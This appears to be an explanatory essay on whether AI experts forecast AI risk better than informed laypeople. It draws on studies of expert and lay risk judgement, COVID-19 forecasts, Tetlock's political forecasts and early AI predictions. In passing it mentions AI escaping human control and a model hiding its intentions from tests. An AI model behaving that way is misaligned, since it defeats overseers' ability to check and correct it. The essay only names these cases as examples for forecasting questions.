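# Are AI experts better judges of AI risk than informed laypeople?

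## The competence objection and what judging a risk well means

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm. The harms range from a medical chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice, to a criminal using a model to break into a power company's network, to an AI system escaping human control and causing human extinction. Nobody knows how likely the more serious of these harms are, but governments still have to set policy, so they need estimates. The competence objection holds that experts should supply those estimates and that ordinary citizens should have little say because they can't judge the matter.

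The competence objection concerns facts and probabilities, such as how likely a danger is. Some answers to that question are better than others, so we can ask who tends to give the better ones. How much danger is worth accepting for better medicine is a question of values, which a degree in computer science doesn't settle.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Judging AI risk well depends on specialised knowledge.
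2. AI experts have that knowledge, and it makes their judgements markedly more accurate than laypeople's.
3. Laypeople cannot close the gap, either by reading a good briefing or by listening to experts and weighing what they say.

So where lay judgement departs from the experts', it deserves little weight.

The argument depends heavily on the word "markedly" in premise 2. If experts were only slightly more accurate, that would be a reason to lean slightly their way, but not to ignore everyone else. The argument depends just as much on premise 3, because if a weekend of reading brought a citizen most of the way to an expert's accuracy, the sensible response to public ignorance would be to provide that reading. The conclusion also assumes that experts agree with one another closely enough for a layperson to disagree with them as a group. Where experts are evenly divided, a layperson will agree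 with some of them whichever side he or she takes.

All of this is open to evidence, and the premises may well hold for some questions about AI and fail for others.

### Where the objection comes from

The competence objection applies an old argument about democracy to AI risk. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) compares voters to surgeons and ships' captains, because nobody should have to trust their life to an incompetent one. Brennan's main example is a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant. Brennan thinks the verdict has no authority even if the defendant is guilty, because the jurors reached it carelessly. Voters also impose momentous decisions on other people, so Brennan would take the vote from the badly ignorant, perhaps through an exam.

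David Estlund, a philosopher who defends democracy, grants in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Brennan replies that it is enough to keep the incompetent from ruling, which doesn't require putting experts in charge.

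Brennan and Estlund both assume that some people know the relevant truths better than others. For AI risk, that difference, or at least its size, is in dispute. Two points from their exchange apply anyway. Brennan allows that a voter who knows nothing about the candidates might still be competent if she has good grounds to trust a well-informed sister, which is the route to competence that premise 3 rules out. Estlund worries that people who pass a test of knowledge may share a hidden bias that cancels out what they know. For AI experts, an obvious candidate is a favorable view of AI, since people who choose to spend their careers building a technology probably thought well of it to begin with.

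Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, sets out the competence objection as it applies to AI before arguing for a mix of expert and public control. The objection is that specialists understand the systems and the public doesn't, that scare stories and hype distort public beliefs, and that AI moves faster than public deliberation. Ter-Minassian also cites the French philosopher of science Étienne Klein's point that scientists establish truths by testing, not by voting. The argument from speed supports letting whoever is on duty act first, but it doesn't show whose judgement is more accurate. Klein's point is sound where a test exists, but nobody can run a test for human extinction, so the experts' view of that risk is also a matter of judgement.

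On the other side, Ter-Minassian describes the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 citizens chosen by lot worked with experts over seven sessions and produced 149 policy proposals. This is decent evidence that laypeople can engage with a technical subject, but it bears only weakly on premise 3, because policy proposals can't be marked right or wrong the way forecasts can.

### Who counts as an expert

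*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of research on expert judgements of accident risk, distinguishes two meanings of "expert". An expert can be a person whose opinion gets extra weight because of qualifications and experience, or a person whose forecasts are unusually accurate. People who make the competence objection identify experts by their qualifications and then assume that their forecasts are accurate, which needs to be checked.

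Even by qualifications alone, "AI expert" covers people who know quite different things, and each of them is close to being a layperson on some part of AI risk. Machine-learning researchers build and train models and understand how they work, as far as anyone does. AI safety researchers study how models go wrong and how to prevent it. They have probably thought about extinction more than the others, though they may have been worried about it before they became experts. Employees of AI companies may have used models that the public has never seen. Economists know about automation and growth, and policy specialists know what governments can do and how long it takes.

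Who counts as an expert can change the answer a good deal. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) re-examines a collection of published predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had reported that the experts in it predicted much like the non-experts. But they had misread their own spreadsheet, treating a column on how each person argued for a prediction as a column on who was an expert. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was counted in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), 8% of predictions put it more than 75 years away, compared with 23% among other AI researchers and 50% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data are very sparse, and they show only that the groups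 differed, not which of them was right.

### Who counts as a layperson

The laypeople who matter most for premise 3 are informed ones, who have no professional knowledge of AI but have received or sought good information on the question. Studies often use other people as stand-ins for them.

One stand-in is the public sample, survey respondents from the general population who typically answer with little or no briefing and little reason to try hard. If they do worse than experts, that supports premise 2 but not premise 3, because they had no chance to catch up. Rae and Alexander note that, in research on other risks, age, education and culture all affect how people see danger, so a gap between experts and the public may have nothing to do with expertise unless the study matches the two groups on such traits.

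The other stand-in is the superforecaster, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, usually without specialist knowledge of the topic. Superforecasters were the comparison group in a 2022 tournament on extinction and other catastrophes. They are laypeople about AI because they don't work in it, but they aren't typical citizens. Researchers first identified them through a competition to forecast news events, mainly political ones, and Rae and Alexander note that they may have won because they knew more about current affairs, not because they had a skill that would transfer to other subjects. If superforecasters match AI experts, then a person can judge well without professional knowledge of AI, which counts against premise 1. But that wouldn't show that an ordinary citizen given briefing materials would do as well.

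An informed layperson probably falls somewhere between the two groups used as stand-ins, but this is a guess. A study that briefed ordinary people and then scored their judgments would be better evidence than inferences from either group.

### How to score a forecast

Accuracy is closeness to what turns out to be true. Rae and Alexander explain it with a jar of marbles. If the jar holds 250, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230.

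Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happen, and overconfident if only half do.

The Brier score puts a number on the accuracy of a probability. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the result:

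Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who says 90% every time leans the right way on seven of the ten, but is overconfident and so averages 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time. A third forecaster, who can tell the events apart, says 90% for the seven that happen and 10% for the three that don't, and averages 0.01. So calibration alone isn't much of an achievement. We would hope that an expert, like the third forecaster, can say which events will happen.

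Scoring works only for questions whose answers are known, and even then it works badly for rare events. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance this decade, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, which favours the first person only slightly, since both thought the disaster unlikely. It would take many similar questions to find out which of them judges such risks better. There are no similar questions for extinction, and nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if it happened.

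### Three sources of expert advantage

Why would an expert forecast better than anyone else? Rae and Alexander give three possible reasons.

Experts may know things that other people don't, including things they have learned from experience and can't put into words. They may also understand causes. A civil engineer, for example, can use knowledge of how strong steel is to work out whether a particular bridge will stand, even if its design is new. Finally, some people may be good at forecasting in any subject because they spot trends, use statistics properly and extrapolate sensibly.

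In AI these advantages tend to belong to different people. A company employee may have private information about an unreleased model. A machine-learning researcher can explain why a particular training method produces a particular fault. Superforecasters have the general skill, if there is one, but usually lack the other two advantages. A researcher's training doesn't guarantee that they can turn a sound understanding of a system into a sensible probability. Rae and Alexander cite earlier work that distinguishes how much experts know about a subject from how well they can express that knowledge as a number.

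The three also differ in how much a layperson could pick up. Private information isn't available until somebody publishes it. An understanding of causes takes years to build, but laypeople can learn some of it from others. A person who couldn't have discovered why a bridge is unsafe can often follow the explanation. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong went further, arguing that a little knowledge about a field helps a forecaster but more doesn't improve accuracy. Rae and Alexander report that view as a challenge to the usual presumption in favour of experts, but don't endorse it. If Armstrong was right, a decent briefing could supply most of what matters, and premise 3 would be in serious doubt.

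Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement of risk plausibly deserves special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms", such as the load on a structure or the spread of a fire, where a few physical laws from a single field largely determine the outcome. They contrast these with climate change, where a physicist has an advantage in predicting what a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will do to global temperature, but no comparable advantage in predicting how the world's governments will respond. All three sources are weakest where there is little relevant history and nobody understands the mechanism well.

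Their review covers rare industrial accidents, and they never tested anyone on AI. They say that expert agreement about how something works should be an important part of any prediction, and that everyone should be less confident when experts disagree.

### When experience teaches

Experience produces skill only under certain conditions, so a veteran doesn't necessarily have better judgment than a well-read amateur. In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that researchers had concentrated on experts and neglected the tasks they perform. He held that competence requires a suitable task as well as knowledge, the right traits, thinking skills and good strategies. Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. The second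 group did worse because they had harder things to predict, not because they were less clever.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar view from opposite directions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how badly professionals' intuitions can fail, while Gary Klein had spent his admiring the intuitions of firefighters and nurses. They agreed that trustworthy intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, because such signs exist and the commander soon sees whether the building falls. A stock picker mostly can't learn which shares will rise, because the price already reflects any public sign of a rise.

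Kahneman and Klein also found that skill varies within a single profession. Auditors can be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much less good at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People don't sense where their own competence ends. Kahneman and Klein suggest that professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements become confident in them, then carry that confidence over to long-term judgements, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

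Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who kept correctly predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician was feeling their tongues without washing hands in between, which infected them. In AI safety, a prediction can instead prevent the harm it describes. If a researcher warns of a fault and the developers fix it, the warning looks like a false alarm to outsiders because no harm followed.

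Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conclusions may not apply to an expert who reasons from an explicit model. Such an expert might do well even on a question that no amount of practice could prepare anyone for, but the model has to be right, and someone has to have checked it against evidence.

### Tomorrow's failure and extinction by 2100

Suppose an engineer who runs a company's customer-service chatbot has to predict whether a change to its instructions will make it give out wrong refund amounts tomorrow. The engineer has seen hundreds of such changes and can check the prediction against the logs by tomorrow evening. The causes are local, and the engineer has private information about the system. This question meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and it is close to the sort of mechanism for which Rae and Alexander would give experts special standing. The fit is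 imperfect because models change often, and an engineer's sense of an old model may not hold for its replacement. Still, a layperson would be foolish to overrule the engineer here.

Judging whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 requires a view on how capable AI systems will become, whether they will act against human interests or help someone who wants to, whether safeguards will catch the problem, how companies and governments will behave under pressure, and whether any people could survive the result. Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about the earlier topics but have no special training in the later ones. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has made the same complaint about experts in nuclear engineering and AI, warning in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* that "you have to be careful about who you call an expert."

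Experts judging the risk of extinction from AI have no record of past cases to learn from, and the answer is more than seventy years away. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed an easier question, when human-level AI will arrive, using Shanteau's list of what makes a task good or bad for experts. The question did badly on nearly every count, and worst on feedback. Extinction is even harder to predict, since it depends on that arrival and on much else. Armstrong and his colleagues advised experts to break the problem into parts, which would help here too. A researcher might give a well-founded answer to "could a model with these abilities hide its intentions from this kind of test?" while having no better idea than anyone else whether AI will cause extinction.

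None of this makes laypeople good at the question. Armstrong and colleagues argue that whatever undermines an expert's judgement also undermines a non-expert's, and that the expert at least has some training that might help. But the competence objection holds only if experts are markedly better judges than laypeople, and the usual reasons for expecting that are weak for extinction by 2100. Most questions about AI risk, such as whether criminals will use AI in a major cyberattack within three years, fall somewhere between the refund and extinction. On those questions, an expert's knowledge of the technology should help, and so should a general sense of how often predicted disasters happen on time.

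One way to decide whose long-term AI forecasts to trust is to test people on questions that resolve soon, but risk analysts have argued for decades about whether a similar approach works. In the Classical Method, experts first answer questions to which the organisers already know the answers, and those who do well get more weight on the real question. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object, in Rae and Alexander's account, that the test questions mostly reward skill at handling probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little could outrank an overconfident specialist who is closer to the truth. Roger Cooke, who defends the method, replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration fails to carry over to the real question. They had not settled the dispute twenty-five years after the method first appeared. The same doubt applies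 to using scores on next year's AI questions to infer who is right about 2100.

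## Experts and laypeople compared on other dangers

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people judge everyday dangers. Death counts exist for many of these dangers, so researchers can check premise 2 of the competence objection, that experts are markedly more accurate than laypeople.

### Judging what kills people

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how often people die from each of 41 causes. The estimates rose with the real figures, but people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some causes regardless of how common they were. The study included no experts, but Shanteau suggested at the time that people who deal with such deaths at work, such as life insurance analysts, might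 do better (recounted in Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*).

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who also worked on the study, added experts to the comparison in *Rating the Risks*. They asked 15 experts and three lay groups (League members, students, and members of a community service club for business and professional people) to rank 30 activities and technologies, including handguns and power mowers, by risk. Each participant gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

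The experts rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the laypeople did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky. Slovic and his colleagues then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings correlated with those estimates at 0.92, where 1 would mean that ratings rose exactly in line with deaths. The lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62.

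The experts' advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups probably weren't answering the same question. The experts seem to have read "risk" as deaths per year, while the laypeople's ratings also followed how much they dreaded each hazard and how bad a disaster it could cause. Slovic and his colleagues worked out from respondents' other answers that almost 40% of them expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. Someone who rates nuclear power as very risky for that reason may still know that it kills few people in a normal year.

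Wright and colleagues add that 15 people is a small sample, and that nobody is likely to be an expert on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans alike. Also, no count of deaths from nuclear power existed, so the "true" figure was a technical estimate, and the experts were rated accurate on that item for agreeing with other experts.

### Nine studies and a test of underwriters

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had by then compared the two groups, and found little evidence that experts judged risk more accurately than laypeople, or even differently.

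The later studies included toxicologists, nuclear scientists, computer scientists and others. Most reported that experts saw less danger than the public did, although Slovic's experts had rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than the lay groups did. But only Slovic's study had checked the judgements against real frequencies. The others showed that the two groups disagreed, but not which was right. The groups also differed in social and demographic traits, which could explain some of the disagreement. The evidence that experts were better judges was therefore thin, but this did not show that experts and laypeople were equally good.

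Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, ran the sort of test that Shanteau had suggested. Their experts were life underwriters, who assess how likely an insurance applicant is to die early, and their laypeople were university students. The researchers avoided the word "risk" and asked both groups to estimate two frequencies: how likely people are to die of a condition, and how likely they are to die of it once they have it. The chief underwriter said the second was the essence of the job.

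The expert underwriters and the students both ranked the conditions in roughly the right order, and both overestimated the chances of dying. The students did no worse than the underwriters on direct estimates. The underwriters were better at estimating how many times deadlier one condition was than another, though both groups made the ratios too small. Overall, the underwriters did slightly better on several measures.

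Wright and his colleagues think underwriters did barely better than students, despite assessing deaths for a living, because they get poor feedback. Insurers train junior underwriters to agree with senior ones, and an underwriter who misjudges an applicant may not find out for twenty years. An independent replication would be useful, since Wright and Rowe had also written the sceptical review.

### The April 2020 pandemic forecasts

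The best evidence in the experts' favour comes from the first months of COVID-19. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to make four predictions for the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers, but included 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. For each question, people gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

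Some laypeople found the instructions hard to follow, so Recchia and his colleagues mainly compared the experts with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. Each cell in the table gives the group's median guess, then its typical error (a guess of half or double the right answer is off by a factor of 2), then the share of people whose range contained the answer. That share should be about 75%.

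| Question | Answer | Experts | Most numerate quarter of laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000; factor of 2.5; 36% | 25,000; factor of 3.3; 16% | 20,000; factor of 3.8; 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million; factor of 3.2; 40% | 800,000; factor of 8.0; 12% | 250,000; factor of 25.5; 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10; factor of 2.0; 42% | 30; factor of 5.6; 10% | 50; factor of 9.2; 10% |
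| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5; factor of 2.0; 57% | 30; factor of 3.2; 27% | 40; factor of 4.0; 20% |

The experts did better on every question, and adjusting for age and sex didn't remove their lead over laypeople as a whole. But they were still not very good, and their median guess for British deaths was well under half the real number. Every group was also overconfident, laypeople much more so than experts. A well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained about three of the four correct answers. The average expert's ranges contained 1.8, compared with 0.7 for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for laypeople as a whole.

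The numerate laypeople's guesses about the number of deaths were close to the experts', and the difference in the typical factor of error fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was much wider for guesses about how deadly the virus was, and Recchia and his colleagues suspect that the experts had simply seen the early published estimates.

The infections question seems to reflect the same missing fact. If 25,000 people die and the virus kills 30 in every 1,000 it infects, about 830,000 people have caught it, which is almost exactly what the numerate laypeople guessed. With the experts' figure of 9.5 deaths per 1,000, the same arithmetic gives about 2.6 million, much nearer to the experts' 4 million. These are group medians, so individuals may not have reasoned this way. But the pattern suggests that a one-sentence briefing could have closed much of the gap on three of the four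 questions. Nobody gave these laypeople such a briefing, so the survey didn't test premise 3.

The comparison is limited because Recchia and his colleagues recruited the experts through social media and gave participants little reason to think hard. They point out, though, that a stricter choice of experts would probably have widened the gap, if it had changed it at all. Three of the four "answers" also depend on Imperial College London's October 2020 estimate of the virus's deadliness.

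The survey also provides little evidence about laypeople who practise forecasting. Recchia and his colleagues cite work in which users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, beat infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But in early May 2020, a group of American experts came closer than Metaculus users when forecasting COVID-19 deaths in the United States by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 256,000, Metaculus users gave 197,000, and the official count was 379,705. Both groups' 80% ranges included the official count.

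### Forecasting with the figures to hand

In a contest a year later, non-experts had much better information. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, invited anyone to forecast Britain's weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Ninety people took part between May and August 2021, and 21 of them reported professional experience in infectious-disease modelling or a related field. The website showed past figures, vaccination rates and the share of tests coming back positive. Participants could also consult any other source, including published models, and those who registered got weekly emails on how they had done. The non-experts were therefore fairly close to informed laypeople.

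Bosse and his colleagues pooled each group's forecasts and scored them with a measure that penalises ranges for being too wide or for missing the answer. Lower is better, and the combined forecast of all participants scores 1. For cases two weeks ahead, the experts scored 1.06 and the non-experts 1.07. For deaths, the experts scored 1.03 and the non-experts 1.14, but scoring the death forecasts by proportional error instead put the non-experts ahead, at 1.06 to 1.29. The experts judged their own uncertainty about cases better. Their 90% ranges contained the real number 77% of the time, against 54% for the non-experts. For deaths, the figure was 77% for both groups.

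The two groups did about equally well, and at two weeks ahead the combined forecast beat both. But only about eight experts and eleven non-experts took part in a typical week, and most people forecast only once. Members of the research team submitted 22% of the forecasts. The non-experts had also volunteered for a forecasting contest, which most citizens would not do.

Knowledge of a particular place doesn't guarantee an advantage either. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Munday, Rosello and colleagues asked 15 specialists, eight of them from the World Health Organization, which districts would have cases the following month (*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, 2025). The specialists' combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of two mathematical models that used little beyond past cases, population and location. In January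 2020 the specialists gave the district of Beni no chance of having more than 20 cases, and it had 22. The study included no laypeople, but a layperson who could run one of the models would have made forecasts about as accurate as the specialists'.

### Politics, borders and the bomb

Some of the hardest questions about AI risk concern what governments and companies will do, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades testing forecasts of political behaviour. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected specialists' forecasts of political and economic events one to five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. Specialists struggled to forecast events in their own field better than well-read people from other fields did. They also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed changes of leader, changes of policy and movements in economic indicators would happen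 about as often as usual.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the common reading of the book as proof that experts do no better than chance. The outsiders in the book's main comparison were highly educated specialists in other fields, so the comparison is evidence of how much a specialism adds, but much weaker evidence about ordinary citizens.

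The same paper scores a small set of much longer-range forecasts that Tetlock gathered in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change, through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock counted people as specialists if they had worked or published on the topic.

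On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. Someone who gave every country the same probability, equal to the actual rate at which countries on the list went nuclear, would have scored about 0.08. The specialists were good at picking out the right countries. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. Tetlock and his colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger that their careers depended on. The specialists did overestimate it, but by less than the other forecasters.

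The specialists' advantage disappeared on borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. The paper doesn't establish why, but the reason may be that a bomb programme leaves evidence for years beforehand and specialists know where to look for it. The test was rough, since it had as few as four specialists in 1988 and participants had about a minute to think about each country.

Tetlock also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war, the closest topic in these studies to human extinction. On average, the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years. Their estimates for 100 years hardly differed, at 40% for the specialists and 42% for the others.

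### Social trends

Social scientists were less accurate than one might expect at forecasting changes in society, their own subject. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative recruited 86 teams of researchers in 2020 to predict 12 measures of American society month by month for a year, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. The organisers gave the teams and 802 members of the American public the same past data, covering about three years.

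Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did better on four of the 12 measures (life satisfaction, polarisation and two kinds of gender bias), but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. The teams also struggled to beat three very simple statistical methods, including extending a straight line and repeating the historical average. They beat all three on just one measure. In a second round six months later, with 120 teams and newer data, they beat all three on five measures.

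Among the scientists, teams still did better if they had expertise in the particular trend they were predicting. They also did better if they mixed disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. A careful layperson could copy at least the last two habits. The pandemic had just begun, which made social trends harder for anyone to predict.

*The tournament*, from the University of Waterloo, describes a later contest on health, war, the economy and climate among superforecasters, experts and members of the public. *Predicting progress*, which appears to study the same contest, examined what the accurate forecasters among 520 participants had in common. Intellectual humility, or readiness to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, consistently predicted accuracy, and humble forecasters updated their predictions more often. Seeing other people's varied predictions didn't help, so citizens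 who are shown a range of opinion may also need guidance in weighing it.

### Where expertise paid

Expertise helped most when laypeople lacked particular facts relevant to the answer, such as early estimates of how deadly a virus was or signs that a country was building a bomb. The nuclear specialists' Brier score was about 40% lower than the other forecasters'. In the April 2020 survey, the numerate laypeople's typical factor of error was between 1.3 and 2.8 times the experts'. Expertise brought no measurable benefit for border changes or most of the social trends, and a small benefit for the underwriters.

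The gap also tended to be smaller when the laypeople had better information. Unbriefed laypeople did far worse than experts in April 2020, while volunteers who had the figures roughly matched experts in 2021. That counts only moderately against premise 3, because the two groups of laypeople were very different and so were the questions. Forecasting cases for the next two weeks from a chart is easier than forecasting the whole first year of a new pandemic. A cleaner test would have given half of the 2,086 laypeople a page on the early estimates before they answered the same four questions.

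For each question about AI risk, then, it makes sense to ask whether experts know facts that would change a layperson's answer. They plainly do when the question is whether a particular model can find flaws in software. They may know far fewer such facts about how governments will react to an AI disaster, which looks more like the border questions. Even where experts clearly judge better than laypeople, the ranges they predict are probably too narrow. In April 2020, most of the experts gave a range for British Covid deaths that missed the real number.

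## AI researchers' predictions from the 1950s to 2012

Critics of AI experts often cite the field's early predictions, some of which were wrong by decades. AI researchers made these predictions between 1955 and 2012, mostly with older methods in mind, and nearly all concern when human-level AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. But they show how well people with professional knowledge of AI foresaw the future of their own field. That is relevant to premise 2 of the competence objection, that experts are markedly more accurate than laypeople.

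### What the pioneers predicted

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It requested that ten men spend two months of 1956 studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time. This was optimistic, and nobody came close to solving any of the four that summer, but the proposal gives no date for human-level AI. According to a verdict quoted in a comment on *AI prediction case study 1*, the group's deeper mistake was to assume that because they could capture part of their understanding of a concept in a formal model, they could capture all of it.

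Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, did give dates. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published an address that Simon had delivered in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. It made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it;
2. a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
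3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value";
4. "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's warning that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". The chess prediction came true in May 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Computers also proved important theorems, decades late. The other two predictions are hard to judge because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to approve of the music or how to count psychological theories.

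Simon never accepted that the forecasts had failed. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an exchange of emails, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. That assessment is generous, since the chess forecast was for ten years and took forty to come true. But Simon was right that a computer could beat the world champion, which some people who knew far more about chess doubted even in 1997. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admits he had expected Kasparov to win easily.

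Early AI researchers also expected chess to teach them more about intelligence in general than it did. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a history of the field that says young researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue, the program that eventually beat the world champion, could only play chess.

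Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers usually date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The forecast failed by either deadline, 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face services. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, the economic principle that people can keep the jobs where machines outdo them by least, even if machines are better at everything. The passage therefore qualifies his forecast about employment but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong.

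Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". That claim is hard to fault because he said only that they "may". In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

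The most extreme forecast is one that Minsky denied making. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him, so the quotation is not reliable evidence of what he thought. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach misspells the name of the robot he is describing, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagines the robot exploring the moon when it could barely manage a straight corridor. One of the robot's makers said that his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also reports that other researchers said "give us 15 years", but that claim depends on the same reporting.

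Later writers added errors. American Heritage (2001) claims that Minsky said in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". In Darrach's article, Minsky says they might keep us as pets if we're lucky, and he doesn't say when.

### Hubert Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of these forecasts. His arguments drew on phenomenology, the study of how people experience the world. He attacked the field in a 1965 RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and expanded the report into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He had no professional background in AI but had studied the research closely, so he was a kind of informed layperson, though a highly educated one.

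AI researchers of the time mostly wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that people instead think by recognising patterns, sensing which features of a situation matter and tolerating ambiguity, and that they can't spell out how they do it. If he was right, a program that proved simple theorems was not a first step towards one that could understand a conversation, because understanding a conversation required abilities that proving simple theorems didn't.

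Dreyfus was right about the prospects of the methods then in use, and Simon and Minsky were wrong. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had found that techniques that worked on carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones. Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus's arguments to be poor, as some historians of the field consider them, but after reading the report he judged them "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons".

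Dreyfus's arguments held up well for hand-written rules and messy everyday problems, but he overstated them by applying them to machines in general. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser notes, his argument applied only to a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. Today's leading AI systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, which fits his diagnosis, but they still run on digital computers. A machine also doesn't have to think like a person to do as well as one. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, which no grandmaster does. Simon and Toshinori Munakata argued that its improvement over the previous year came mainly from better chess knowledge, but its combination of knowledge and enormous search was still very different from human play.

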